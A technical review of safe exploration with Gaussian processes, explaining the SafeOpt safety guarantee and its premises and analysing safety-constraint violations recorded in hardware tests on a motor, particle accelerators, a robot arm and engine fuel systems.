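# Safety violations in hardware tests of safe exploration with Gaussian processes

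## What does the safety guarantee promise?

Safe exploration with Gaussian processes is a way to search for good settings on a real machine while avoiding those that would harm it. In each trial, a computer adjusts a few numerical settings, runs the machine briefly, measures how well it performed and how close it came to its limits, and uses the measurements to choose the settings for the next trial. A statistical model called a Gaussian process (GP) predicts the results of untried settings. The safety guarantee, which comes from a theorem about this model, is that with high probability no trial in the whole search crosses a limit.

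Engineers test settings on the machine itself when no model of it is good enough. Usually they are tuning a controller, the program that turns measured errors into commands, by adjusting its gains, which set how strongly it reacts. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned six gains for an electric motor whose controller has an outer loop for speed and two inner loops for current. The loops interact, so the gains have to be chosen together, and the best values also depend on friction, delays and saturation that the design model leaves out. Bad gains can make the motor unstable or send excessive current through it.

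Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) faced the same problem with a small drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. The drone's built-in controller was proprietary, so they had no model of it. They wanted to add a position controller and find two gains for it that would move the drone one metre sideways quickly and smoothly. They let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive values that were certain to cause a crash. They started with both gains at −0.4, which flew stably but badly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model to all past trials and uses it to choose the next one. It would have begun by trying 0.1 for both gains, which makes the drone unstable, because the model's predictions were most uncertain there.

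Bayesian optimization on hardware is common. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied it to real controllers and robots, all but one of which used a GP as the model. Most of these searches tolerate some bad trials, even when the final setting has to satisfy a constraint, whereas safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to satisfy it.

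### The statistical model

Let $g(a)$ be a quantity that decides safety when the machine runs with setting $a$, for instance the smallest distance to an obstacle during the trial. Nobody knows $g$ beforehand, and each trial yields one noisy reading of it at one setting. A GP treats the unknown values of $g$ as random quantities, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before the first trial that distribution has a mean, usually zero, and a covariance that comes from the kernel $k(a,a')$, a function that states how strongly the values at two settings should resemble each other. After $n$ readings, collected in a vector $y$, the rules for conditioning Gaussian variables give a prediction at every setting:

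$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} k_n(a)$$

Here $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, and $k_n(a)$ holds those between $a$ and each tried setting. The posterior mean $\mu_n(a)$ is a weighted sum of the readings. The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n(a)$ is small near tried settings and returns to its starting value far from them. Because the readings $y$ do not appear in the second formula, a reading far from the prediction moves the mean but, as long as the kernel stays fixed, leaves the same uncertainty as a reading close to the prediction.

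Kernels come with adjustable numbers, the hyperparameters. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Matérn kernel, in which resemblance falls off with distance:

$$k(a,a') = \kappa^2\,(1+\sqrt{3}\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}$$

where $r$ is the distance between the settings divided by the length scale. Two settings half a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.78. At one length scale it is 0.48, and at two it is 0.14. The prior variance $\kappa^2$ fixes how large the function's values should be, and the noise variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ how far a reading may stray from the truth. On the drone the length scale was 0.05 for both gains, about a fourteenth of the range each could take. The team chose these numbers by judgement before flying. They are assumptions about the machine, and everything that follows inherits them.

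### One cycle of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm from which most later methods descend. The paper tested it on synthetic functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation. The drone tests were its first use on a real robot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) then extended it to several safety functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$, each with its own threshold $h_i$ and separate from the performance being optimized. One cycle of this version runs as follows.

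1. The search begins with at least one setting known to be safe, and a reading of each safety function there.
2. For every candidate setting and every safety function, the algorithm computes a lower bound, $l_i(a) = \mu_i(a) - \beta\,\sigma_i(a)$. The confidence factor $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations by which the interval extends below and above the mean. (Some papers write this number as $\sqrt{\beta}$.)
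3. It certifies every setting whose lower bounds all clear their thresholds, $l_i(a) \ge h_i$. These settings, with the initial ones, form the certified safe set.
4. Within that set it looks for settings that might perform best, and for settings near the edge where a good reading would allow it to certify new neighbours. From these two groups it picks the setting with the widest confidence interval.
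5. The machine runs with that setting, the sensors return new readings, the GP takes them in, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. It has one safety function with threshold 0, the Matérn kernel with $\kappa = 1$, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and $\beta = 2$. The reading at the starting setting is 2. Half a length scale away, the model then predicts 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so the lower bound is about 0.3 and the setting enters the certified set. A full length scale away, the prediction is 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the lower bound is −0.8 and the setting stays outside the set. If the next trial, at half a length scale, returns 1.9, the lower bound at the full length scale rises to 0.13 and the algorithm may test there. If the trial returns 1.5 instead, that bound is −0.28 and the setting remains excluded.

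The certified set thus grows outward gradually from the starting point, at a rate limited by the measurements. On the drone, the first three of 30 trials lay close together around the initial gains. Later trials were spread coarsely over the enlarged certified region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to set the threshold somewhat below the starting controller's performance, because if the two had been equal, no neighbouring setting could have been certified.

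To decide which neighbouring settings were safe, the 2015 algorithm also used a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the function can change from one setting to the next. The drone experiments omitted the constant and used only the GP's intervals to classify settings as safe. A wrong constant can lead to unsafe trials, and the kernel already includes a smoothness assumption.

### The theorem

Let $a_n$ be the setting tried in trial $n$, and let $\delta$ be a failure probability that the user chooses, such as 0.05. If the premises in the next part hold, then

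$$P\big(g_i(a_n) \ge h_i \ \text{ for every trial } n \ge 1 \text{ and every safety function } i\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial of the run is safe. Sui and colleagues proved this for a single safety function. They also proved that the search eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach from the start. In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved the safety result for several safety functions, with and without the Lipschitz constant.

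The proof relies on a lemma that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true functions lie inside their confidence intervals at all settings and in all trials at once. When they do, every certified setting is safe, because its true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the threshold. The lemma is the proof's only source of uncertainty. If the intervals fail at any setting the search visits, no later step catches the error.

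When interpreting hardware results, it matters that the theorem covers the whole run, however long. A per-trial guarantee is much weaker. If each of 30 trials carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 26%. Some recent work proves only the weaker kind, such as the "per-iteration safety" theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026).

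The theorem is also about the true value of $g$, which experiments can measure only with noise. A measurement may fall below the threshold while the true value is above it, or the reverse. Stenger and colleagues, however, write the safety constraint in terms of the noisy measurement.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the function is fixed and only the data are random. The 5% therefore refers to repeated runs on the same machine, each with fresh measurement noise, and not to a population of machines of which 5% are dangerous. This makes the theorem strong, because the guarantee would hold even if an adversary picked the function, provided the function satisfied the premises.

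### The premises

The theorem assumes that the search starts with at least one safe setting, meaning one that actually meets every threshold. In robotics, such a setting often comes from a simulation or an engineer's experience, and it may perform poorly.

The hardest premise to explain concerns the shape of the safety function. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), made up of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps, $f = \sum_j \alpha_j\,k(\cdot,a_j)$, and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures how large and irregular a member of the family is:

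$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(a_i,a_j)$$

The theorem requires that the safety function belong to this family and that its norm stay below a bound $B$. These conditions limit how far the function can fall between two settings. The drop is at most $\|f\|$ times the kernel distance $\sqrt{2(k(a,a)-k(a,a'))}$, which *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses to build its safe sets. In the invented case above, with a norm of 3, the function can drop by at most 1.97 over half a length scale, just under the margin of 2 that the first reading suggested. With a norm of 10, it can drop by 6.6, so the next trial could be far below the threshold.

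Sui and colleagues point out that when the number of candidate settings is finite, as with the drone's grid of 10,000 gain pairs, many kernels make the norm finite automatically. But the user still needs a number for $B$, and a finite norm can be very large. On a continuous range, the function may not even belong to the kernel's family. Fiedler and colleagues note that a function from the family of one squared exponential kernel (a common, very smooth kernel) may lie outside the family of another that differs only in its hyperparameters, so the choice of length scale is part of what the guarantee assumes.

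The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve of some width $R$. Formally, the error $\varepsilon_n$ in each reading must satisfy, given everything that happened before,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(e^{\nu\varepsilon_n} \mid \text{past}\big) \le e^{\nu^2R^2/2} \quad \text{for every real number } \nu$$

Gaussian noise meets the condition, and so does any noise with mean zero and a fixed maximum size. Under this condition, an error larger than $4R$ has a probability below 0.07%, so a sensor that occasionally returns an extreme outlier violates it. The average error must also be zero regardless of what came before, which rules out a sensor with a constant bias. The scenario-programming method instead assumes noise from a distribution that the user can sample, but it still needs a known RKHS norm.

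The confidence factor $\beta$ must be large enough for the lemma to hold given $B$, the noise and the chosen $\delta$. The value of 2 used on the drone was chosen by convention, without calculating whether it met this requirement.

Finally, the safety function has to capture what makes the system unsafe. The theorem cannot ensure this, because it applies to whatever function the user chooses. Wang and colleagues distinguish hard limits, such as those on current or voltage, from soft ones, such as a minimum acceptable performance. A search can stay within a soft limit and still break the machine. In one of the 2016 drone experiments, a limit on tracking error alone allowed controller gains that led to a crash.

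### Permitted failures and false premises

A violation on hardware can have two explanations. One is bad luck, which the theorem allows for. If every premise holds and $\delta$ is 0.05, up to five runs in a hundred may contain a violation on average. In such a run, noise makes a few readings near the edge of the safe region too high, which raises the posterior mean, and the algorithm certifies an unsafe setting. If the run were repeated with fresh noise, the algorithm would most likely not certify that setting.

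The other explanation is that a premise of the guarantee is false. For example, the safety function may drop sharply over a distance shorter than the length scale. The model then predicts a gentle slope there with a narrow confidence interval, and repeated runs may violate the safety constraint at the same place. The value of $\delta$ does not limit how often this happens. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the intervals, which may prevent some violations, but it does not restore the guarantee. The algorithm also gives no warning, because it computes its bounds the same way whether the premises are true or false.

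Repeated runs help distinguish violations that $\delta$ allows from those caused by a false premise. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and all premises are true, ten independent runs would include three or more with a violation at most about once in 9,000 such series, so a tester who saw this should conclude that a premise had failed. One violation in a single run is weaker evidence of a false premise, but it is still evidence when $\delta$ is small. A false premise removes the reason to expect safety but does not make a violation certain. A search with invalid intervals may stay safe because the machine tolerates a wide range of settings or the thresholds are lenient.

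### Guarantees about states

SafeOpt certifies settings as safe. It treats each trial as a whole, with one value for each safety function, and a choice made in one trial does not change the conditions in which the next one starts. A second family of methods uses a GP to learn the machine's dynamics, the rule that determines its next state from its current state (position, speed and so on) and command. These methods choose commands during the motion to keep the state inside a safe set at every moment.

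In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the machine starts in a set of states known to be safe and executes only plans that are safe under a pessimistic interpretation of what it has learned so far. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a learning controller acts freely until the machine nears the boundary of the safe region, where a backup controller computed in advance takes over.

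*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on similar premises: a safe start, Gaussian disturbances, and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model. The bound now applies to the dynamics, which must be regular wherever the machine may travel. Violations are also counted differently. Each moment at which the state leaves the safe set is a violation, so one bad trial can contain hundreds.

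## Which hardware tests recorded violations, and what happened?

Violations on real machines range from a sluggish motor response to the emergency stop of a particle accelerator, and include the 2016 drone crash. In 2019, tuning an autonomous racing car broke safety limits, which Stenger and colleagues attribute to misspecified hyperparameters. They sort the 110 hardware papers in their review by machine, controller and type of problem, but not by violations, so the review gives no violation rate for the field. The evidence has to come from individual papers, and each team set its own limits and chose how to count violations.

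### An electric motor

Wang and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) recorded the largest numbers of violations, in tests on an electric motor. A real-time computer ran the motor's three control loops. Each loop had a proportional gain, which multiplies the present error, and an integral gain, which multiplies the sum of past errors. The speed loop's gains could range from 0.01 to 0.5, and the integral gains of the current loops from 1 to 200. In each trial the motor had to reach a requested speed, and it scored higher if it settled sooner, overshot less and ended closer to that speed.

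Three quantities had thresholds. One was the score itself, which had to stay above a minimum. The other two were

$$G_e = 100 - 40\,e_{ss} \ge 0, \qquad G_u = 100 - 0.001\sum_t u(t)^2 \ge 0$$

where $e_{ss}$ is the speed error that remains after the motor has settled and $u(t)$ is the control signal. The first condition means that the motor must settle within 2.5 radians per second of the requested speed. The starting controller left an error of only 0.067, so the search began far inside this limit. The second condition caps the energy of the control signal and so protects the hardware from excessive current. Wang and colleagues regard $G_u$ as the hard constraint and the other two as soft ones, which steer the search away from poor controllers.

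The team compared six methods designed to be safe, because they considered an unconstrained search too dangerous for the motor. SwarmSafeOpt is a variant of SafeOpt that looks for the next setting with a swarm of moving candidate points. SwarmStageOpt has two stages, first enlarging the certified safe set and then looking for the best setting inside it. SafeCtrlBO, the team's own method, also has two stages. In the first, it tries the setting at the edge of the certified set whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. The three LineBO methods search the six-dimensional space of gains one line at a time. One chooses lines parallel to an axis, one follows an estimated slope, and one chooses lines at random.

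Each method had five runs of 100 trials. The LineBO software could monitor only the performance threshold, so the LineBO runs did not use $G_e$ or $G_u$. The starting controller scored 11.7.

| Method | Thresholds monitored | Violations in five runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmSafeOpt | performance, $G_e$, $G_u$ | 39 | 21.4 |
| SwarmStageOpt | performance, $G_e$, $G_u$ | 61 | 23.7 |
| SafeCtrlBO | performance, $G_e$, $G_u$ | 39 | 28.8 |
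| SafeCoordLineBO | performance | 1 | 13.3 |
| SafeDescentLineBO | performance | 4 | 14.7 |
| SafeRandomLineBO | performance | 5 | 12.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of SafeCtrlBO's violations to the performance threshold, meaning that the motor responded more slowly or overshot further than they wanted. A smaller number came from $G_e$. They report that SafeCtrlBO never broke the hard limit and that they saw no damaging behaviour. For the two Swarm methods, they say only that most violations were of soft thresholds, which does not rule out a few breaches of the hard limit. They do not break down the totals by threshold.

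Crossing the thresholds did no harm because most of them were soft. But their softness does not explain why the search crossed them, since the algorithm treated all three alike and the theorem covers both soft and hard limits.

Wang and colleagues attribute most violations to the expansion stage, when the algorithm deliberately tests the edge of the certified set. At such a setting the lower bound lies almost exactly on the threshold, so the only safety margin is the width of the interval. If the model is even slightly overconfident there, the trial can fail. The problem cannot be unique to SafeCtrlBO's rule for choosing edge settings, since SwarmSafeOpt does not use that rule and recorded the same number of violations. The team adds that wider intervals, shorter length scales or stricter thresholds would reduce violations but require more trials.

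The LineBO results fit this account. If most of SafeCtrlBO's 39 violations concerned performance, it violated the performance threshold at least 20 times, while the LineBO methods did so one to five times. But the LineBO methods also ended with controllers barely better than the initial one. They advanced slowly, so they had fewer chances to reach the limit.

In computer tests before the motor experiment, none of the safe methods violated a threshold. The team ran each method 100 times on each of three synthetic functions, which had two, six and ten inputs. Each run had 150 or 200 trials, for a total of 55,000 trials per method. An optimizer that ignored the thresholds violated them 17,386 times in the same number of trials, so they were not trivially easy to respect. On the motor, SafeCtrlBO had 39 violations in only 500 trials.

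Unlike the synthetic functions, which each had a single threshold and were known exactly to the team, the motor had three thresholds and gave slightly different readings in repeated trials with identical gains because of sensor noise, temperature, load and timing. Wang and colleagues did not run a test to separate these influences. They advise users of safety-critical machines to add physical interlocks, emergency shutdowns or a safety filter based on a model of the machine. They advise against relying on safe Bayesian optimization alone for drones, where one bad controller can cause a crash.

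### Two particle accelerators

In tests on a proton accelerator in Switzerland, a violation meant that the beam shut off. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) at the Paul Scherrer Institute, whose beam carries about 1.3 megawatts. Some protons always stray from the beam and strike the surrounding equipment, and even the thin outer edge of a high-power beam can damage hardware (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics*). HIPA therefore has an interlock, which automatically stops the beam when any monitored signal reaches its limit. This protects the machine, but restarting takes time and interrupts the experiments that use the beam.

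The settings were the strengths of quadrupoles, magnets that focus the beam, in the section leading to the first of two ring-shaped accelerators. The aim was to reduce the overall losses, which the team measured as a weighted sum of about 60 monitors. Safety depended on 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and from the collimators that trim the beam. For each signal $s_i$ with limit $L_i$, they defined

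$$g_i(a) = \frac{s_i(a) - L_i}{L_i} \le 0$$

so that −1 means no loss and 0 means that the signal has reached its limit. The sign is the reverse of the usual SafeOpt convention: here a setting is safe if the *upper* confidence bound stays below zero. Where a signal had a warning level below the one that stops the beam, the team used the warning level as $L_i$, which left some reserve.

Two of their algorithms, C-LineBO-loc and A-LineBO-loc, are LineBO methods that keep each new trial within a tenth of the normalized range from the best setting found so far. They limit the step size because HIPA's own feedback systems need time to stabilize the beam after a large change. C-LineBO-loc adjusts one magnet at a time. A-LineBO-loc first tries a few settings in a small region around the current best, then searches along the direction in which its model predicts the greatest improvement.

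The team let the algorithms adjust 16 magnets at the full production current of about 1.9 milliamperes. C-LineBO-loc triggered an interlock, and its run stopped after 110 steps. A-LineBO-loc completed two runs without triggering one. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary search with no model of the constraints, triggered an interlock after 50 steps. The protection system cut the beam before the computer could register the measurement, so it is unknown how far the signals exceeded their limits.

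Kirschner and colleagues offer two explanations for the violations, each based on a weakness in the early configuration they had used. The configuration merged the 224 signals into one constraint, the largest normalized value at each setting, which saves computing time. It also had no safety margin, so a setting counted as safe as soon as its upper bound fell to zero.

Merging the signals may have produced a function that was not smooth enough for the GP. Each signal may change gradually, but their maximum has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another. Suppose, hypothetically, that the limit is 0 and one signal stays at −0.3 whatever a magnet's strength, while a second starts at −0.8 and rises by 0.2 with each step in that strength. The maximum is −0.3 for the first three trials, −0.2 on the fourth and 0 on the fifth. After three trials, a model of the maximum has only flat data to fit,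 although the second signal is already halfway to its limit. A separate model of that signal would have included the rise from the second trial on. With the merged signal, the confidence interval could be too narrow where the maximum starts to rise towards the limit.

The other explanation is noise. The GP predicts the average level of a signal at a given setting, whereas the interlock responds to the level at each moment. Without a margin, the search could classify a setting as safe when its average was just below the limit, and an ordinary fluctuation could then trigger the interlock and stop the beam.

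A kinked maximum would mean that a premise of the theorem was false. A fluctuation could trigger the interlock even if every premise held and the average always stayed below the limit, because the theorem concerns only the underlying function. Kirschner and colleagues lean towards the kinked maximum, but they do not identify the signal that tripped. If that signal had a separate warning level, noise alone is a less plausible explanation, because the fluctuation would have had to be at least as large as the gap between the warning level and the level that stops the beam.

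A-LineBO-loc used the same faulty configuration in both of its runs, so that configuration led to an interlock in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to show that A-LineBO-loc is the safer algorithm.

To remedy this, the team used a larger margin and shorter length scales. The later configuration had a margin of 0.1, so the search treated a setting as unsafe once the upper bound for any signal came within 10% of its limit. They also recommend plotting the predicted safe range of each setting after the first measurement and asking an experienced operator whether it looks plausible. If the search has already certified a bad setting as safe, the next measurement may leave the certified set empty, because the permitted steps are too small to get back to a safe setting. In that case, they advise returning to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter length scale.

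Kirschner and colleagues show the more cautious settings at work in another experiment on HIPA, at about a twentieth of the production current. The algorithms adjusted five magnets, which the team had deliberately moved away from their good values. None of the safe methods triggered an interlock. Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, triggered one at step 12, and a version of LineBO without constraints triggered one at step 19. CMA-ES crossed a warning level without stopping the beam. This is useful evidence that the constraint model prevented violations, because the unconstrained LineBO differed from the safe methods mainly in lacking one. It is weaker evidence that the more cautious settings solve the earlier problem, because a low current leaves much more room below the limits and five magnets are easier to search over than 16. The team does not show these settings at full current.

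The same paper describes a test on a second machine at the institute, the free-electron laser SwissFEL, which uses pulses of electrons to produce X-rays. Stray electrons there can slowly demagnetize the permanent magnets that generate the X-rays. The algorithms adjusted target positions for the beam (ten according to the text, 24 according to a figure caption) to make the X-ray pulses stronger. The team again merged the loss signals into one constraint, this time from 16 monitors, and observed no losses. Merging did no harm here, but without any losses the search never came near the kind of kink that may have caused the model's wrong predictions at HIPA.

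### A robot arm

A misleading simulation can also cause violations, as it did in a hockey task with a robot arm. In *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), the arm used a floorball stick to hit a puck across a whiteboard, aiming to make it stop on a target. The puck had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table. The target was only 10 centimetres from the boundary of the permitted area, which left little room for error. This is a soft constraint, because sending the puck too far would damage nothing.

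Each stroke consisted of 119 numbers, far too many for an ordinary GP search, so the team first used a simulator to build a collection of strokes that each sent the puck to a different place. They did not know the friction of the real surface, so they simulated each stroke under several friction values and stored the worst safety score. On the real robot, a GP predicted each stroke's safety score by adding a correction, learned from the strokes already tried, to the stored score. As in SafeOpt, the robot could use a stroke only if the lower confidence bound on this prediction was above the safety limit. If the GP is accurate, the chance that any single stroke violates the limit is at most 16% for a confidence factor of 1 and 2.3% for a factor of 2.

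Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times, with 15 strokes each time. The full method recorded no violations. A variant that differed only in its simulation, which used a single randomly drawn friction value, averaged 3.0 violations per repetition, or 24 in 120 strokes (20%). This is more than an accurate GP would allow even with a confidence factor of 1. In a simulated version of the task, the same variant had averaged 0.73 violations in 20 strokes (less than 4%).

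Kaushik and colleagues attribute this variant's weaker results to the lack of variety in its simulations. A real stroke corrects the prediction only for similar strokes. For strokes unlike any already tried, the prediction falls back on the simulated score. If the simulator assumed too much friction, the real puck slides further than predicted, and the GP may certify a stroke as safe based on a wrong simulated score.

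At HIPA, by contrast, Kirschner and colleagues scaled the constraints so that the upper bound for an untried setting was positive, and the search treated the setting as unsafe until nearby measurements suggested otherwise. SafeAPT drops this caution to search faster, and it starts without a stroke already found to be safe on the real robot. The theorem behind SafeOpt therefore never applied to the arm, and the violations are evidence about confidence bounds based on a poor simulation.

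When the team turned off the learning of real safety scores and relied on the simulated ones, violations rose to 4.4 per repetition, so the GP did correct some of the simulator's errors. A standard form of constrained Bayesian optimization, which weights expected improvement by the probability that a stroke is safe, averaged 0.72 violations per repetition. It does not rule out risky strokes, yet it violated the limit less often than the variant that was supposed to exclude them. It also learned the task poorly, with an average best reward before its first violation of 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the single-friction variant and 0.97 for the full method.

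### Fuel systems of engines

Engine developers also use GPs to choose which measurements to take, but their goal is an accurate model of the whole safe operating range rather than one best setting. A common example is the high-pressure rail that feeds fuel to the injectors, where an unsuitable combination of engine speed and pump command can push the pressure past its limit. The published record is less clear here about violations on physical machines.

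Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues, in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, applied safe exploration with Gaussian processes to a petrol engine in a test vehicle and presented the work in September 2016. They expected the algorithm to sometimes choose a point beyond the pressure limit, but this expectation is not a record of an actual violation. If the algorithm chose such a point, the measuring system would retreat to a nearby point inside the limit and take the reading there. They considered even attempted violations a problem because they stress the engine, waste measuring time and risk an emergency shutdown.

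In a rail-pressure example in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024), 2.5% of the points were unsafe with one rule for choosing measurements, and 0.8% were unsafe with another rule that aims to reduce the model's future prediction error. The example is based on a real fuel system, but the unsafe points may not have occurred on a physical engine.

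In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of work from 2018, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) set a pressure limit of 18 megapascals and planned 250 consecutive ramps, each a gradual change in pump command and engine speed. They plot the percentage of unsafe ramps and explain that the physical system interrupts a ramp when it detects excessive pressure. Here too, it is unclear whether the plotted ramps ran on the physical system.

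The safety setting in the fuel-system comparison was very permissive. The algorithm accepts a ramp if the model gives it a probability greater than $1-\alpha$ of staying safe throughout. The safety theorem adds up the risks of the individual ramps, so keeping the total risk over $N$ ramps below $\delta$ requires $\alpha = \delta/N$. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5%, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0002. In the comparison it was at least 0.5, so the required probability of safety was at most 50%. The bound on the total risk is then at least 125, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1. This setting therefore allows unsafe ramps even if the GP is perfectly accurate.

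## How were violations counted, and what does a count of zero show?

At the Swiss proton accelerator, a violation meant the beam shut off. In the electric motor test, it meant one of three quantities had crossed a threshold, and in the hockey task, it meant the puck had slid too close to the edge. These counts are not directly comparable because each depends on what the team chose to count, and the papers do not always state that choice.

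### One run, six counts

Suppose a motor goes through a run of 50 trials with two limits. A soft limit caps the speed error. A hard limit caps the current, with a warning at 8 amperes and an automatic shutdown at 10. Four trials go wrong:

- In trial 12, the speed error is too large.
- In trial 20, the speed error is too large and the current peaks at 8.5 amperes.
- In trial 31, the current peaks at 9 amperes.
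- In trial 40, the protection system cuts the power at 10 amperes, before the computer has saved a reading.

| What the team counts | Count |
|---|---|
| Breaches of either limit, judging the current by its warning level | 5 |
| Trials with at least one such breach | 4 |
| Breaches of the soft limit | 2 |
| Trials in which the current reached the shutdown level | 1 |
| Trials in the saved data in which the current reached the shutdown level | 0 |
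| Runs with at least one breach | 1 of 1 |

The team could truthfully report either 10 breaches per 100 trials or no recorded current above the shutdown level. The count of five breaches is a minimum, because nobody knows the speed error in trial 40.

Only the last row is directly relevant to the safety theorem, because the theorem covers whole runs. A run with one violation has failed as much as a run with fifty. An engineer worried about damage would care more about the row for the shutdown level.

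Some newer methods make a promise about the share of trials instead. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, build on a method that keeps the proportion of violating trials at or below a rate $\alpha$ chosen by the user. In their example of a drug study, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so one treatment in a hundred may breach the limit. After each trial $t$, the algorithm updates a running excess:

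$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha_{\text{algo}})$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial violated the constraint and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ is a target slightly below $\alpha$. A larger excess leads to a larger confidence factor in the next trial. With a 5% target, one violation raises the excess as much as 19 safe trials lower it.

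A run of 100 trials with five violations satisfies this rule at an $\alpha$ of 0.05 but counts as a failure under the SafeOpt theorem. Avery and colleagues tested their method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, so their work adds no hardware evidence, but it shows why a violation rate means little unless the reader knows which guarantee it is meant to test.

### What the motor totals leave open

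SafeCtrlBO, the motor team's own method, had 39 threshold violations in 500 trials, or 7.8 per 100 trials. SwarmSafeOpt had the same rate, and SwarmStageOpt had 12.2 per 100. Wang and colleagues report violations as totals over three thresholds and five runs. SafeCtrlBO never broke the hard limit, so each of its trials could add at most two violations. Its 39 violations therefore came from between 20 and 39 trials, or 4% to 7.8% of the 500.

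The number of runs with at least one violation is even less certain. All 39 violations could have happened in one run, or they could have been spread over all five. The difference matters a great deal for the theorem. If all its premises held and $\delta$ were 0.05, the chance of at least one such run in five could be as high as 23%, so one would be unremarkable. The chance of violations in all five runs would be at most about one in three million. Most violations occurred while the algorithm was enlarging the certified set, which it did in every run, so several runs with violations seem more likely than one. The team shows how the performance scores varied across runs but doesn't report the number of violations in each run, which would have settled the question.

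The totals are also not a fair basis for ranking the six methods. The three LineBO methods had far fewer recorded violations, but their software checked only the performance threshold, so the count left out any breach of the hard limit on control energy. The method with one recorded violation may have put more strain on the hardware than the method with 61. A fair comparison would apply all three thresholds to every method's recorded signals after the experiment, including thresholds the method did not use during its search.

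The totals also depend on how strict the thresholds are. Wang and colleagues point out that they could have removed all the performance violations by setting the performance threshold to minus infinity. Another team with the same motor and more lenient soft limits might have reported far fewer violations without having a safer algorithm.

### True values and readings

The theorem concerns the true value of the safety function, but a hardware test gives noisy readings. Suppose a setting's true value is 0.05 above the threshold and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading falls below the threshold when the error is lower than −0.05, which is half a standard deviation below zero and happens 31% of the time. If the true value is instead 0.05 below the threshold, the reading looks safe equally often.

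The two kinds of mistake rarely cancel out, because a cautious search makes many trials just inside the limit and few just outside it. Suppose a run includes 20 trials with a true margin of 0.05 and two that are 0.05 beyond the limit. On average, between seven and eight of the 22 readings will be below the threshold, although only two trials are true violations.

Noise produces such false alarms even when the GP is perfectly accurate. At the edge of the certified set, the posterior mean lies $\beta$ posterior standard deviations above the threshold. With a confidence factor of 2, an accurate model gives such a setting a 2.3% chance of being truly unsafe. The chance that its next *reading* is unsafe is higher, because the reading adds noise to the uncertainty about the true value:

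$$P(\text{unsafe reading}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,\sigma_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. If the posterior standard deviation equals that of the noise, the result is 7.9%. If it is half as large, the result is 19%. A team that counts readings could thus find three to eight times as many violations at the edge as there really are, with nothing wrong with its model.

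Some of the motor's violations may be false alarms of this kind, since most occurred during the stage in which the algorithm tests the edge, and repeated trials with identical gains gave slightly different readings. The possibility of false alarms also weakens the comparison with the team's synthetic functions, whose true values were known. The number of false alarms among the 39 violations depends on the noise level and the width of the intervals, so it can't be determined from the total alone.

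Averaging four readings of the same setting halves the noise, which lowers the 31% error rate in the first example to 16%. Averaging 16 readings lowers it to 2.3%. But repeating trials takes machine time, and it is a bad idea if the setting might damage the machine. Another option, which takes less machine time, is to refit the GP to all the data after the run and classify the tried settings as probably safe, probably unsafe or undecided. That classification still depends on the model's assumptions.

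Noise can also be real variation between trials rather than sensor error. In the drone experiments, cameras measured the motion accurately, and Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that their noise term mostly represented small differences in the drone's starting position. A poor reading then meant that the drone really had flown badly in that trial, even if the same gains worked well on average. The theorem covers the average, but if the limit protects equipment, the individual flight matters.

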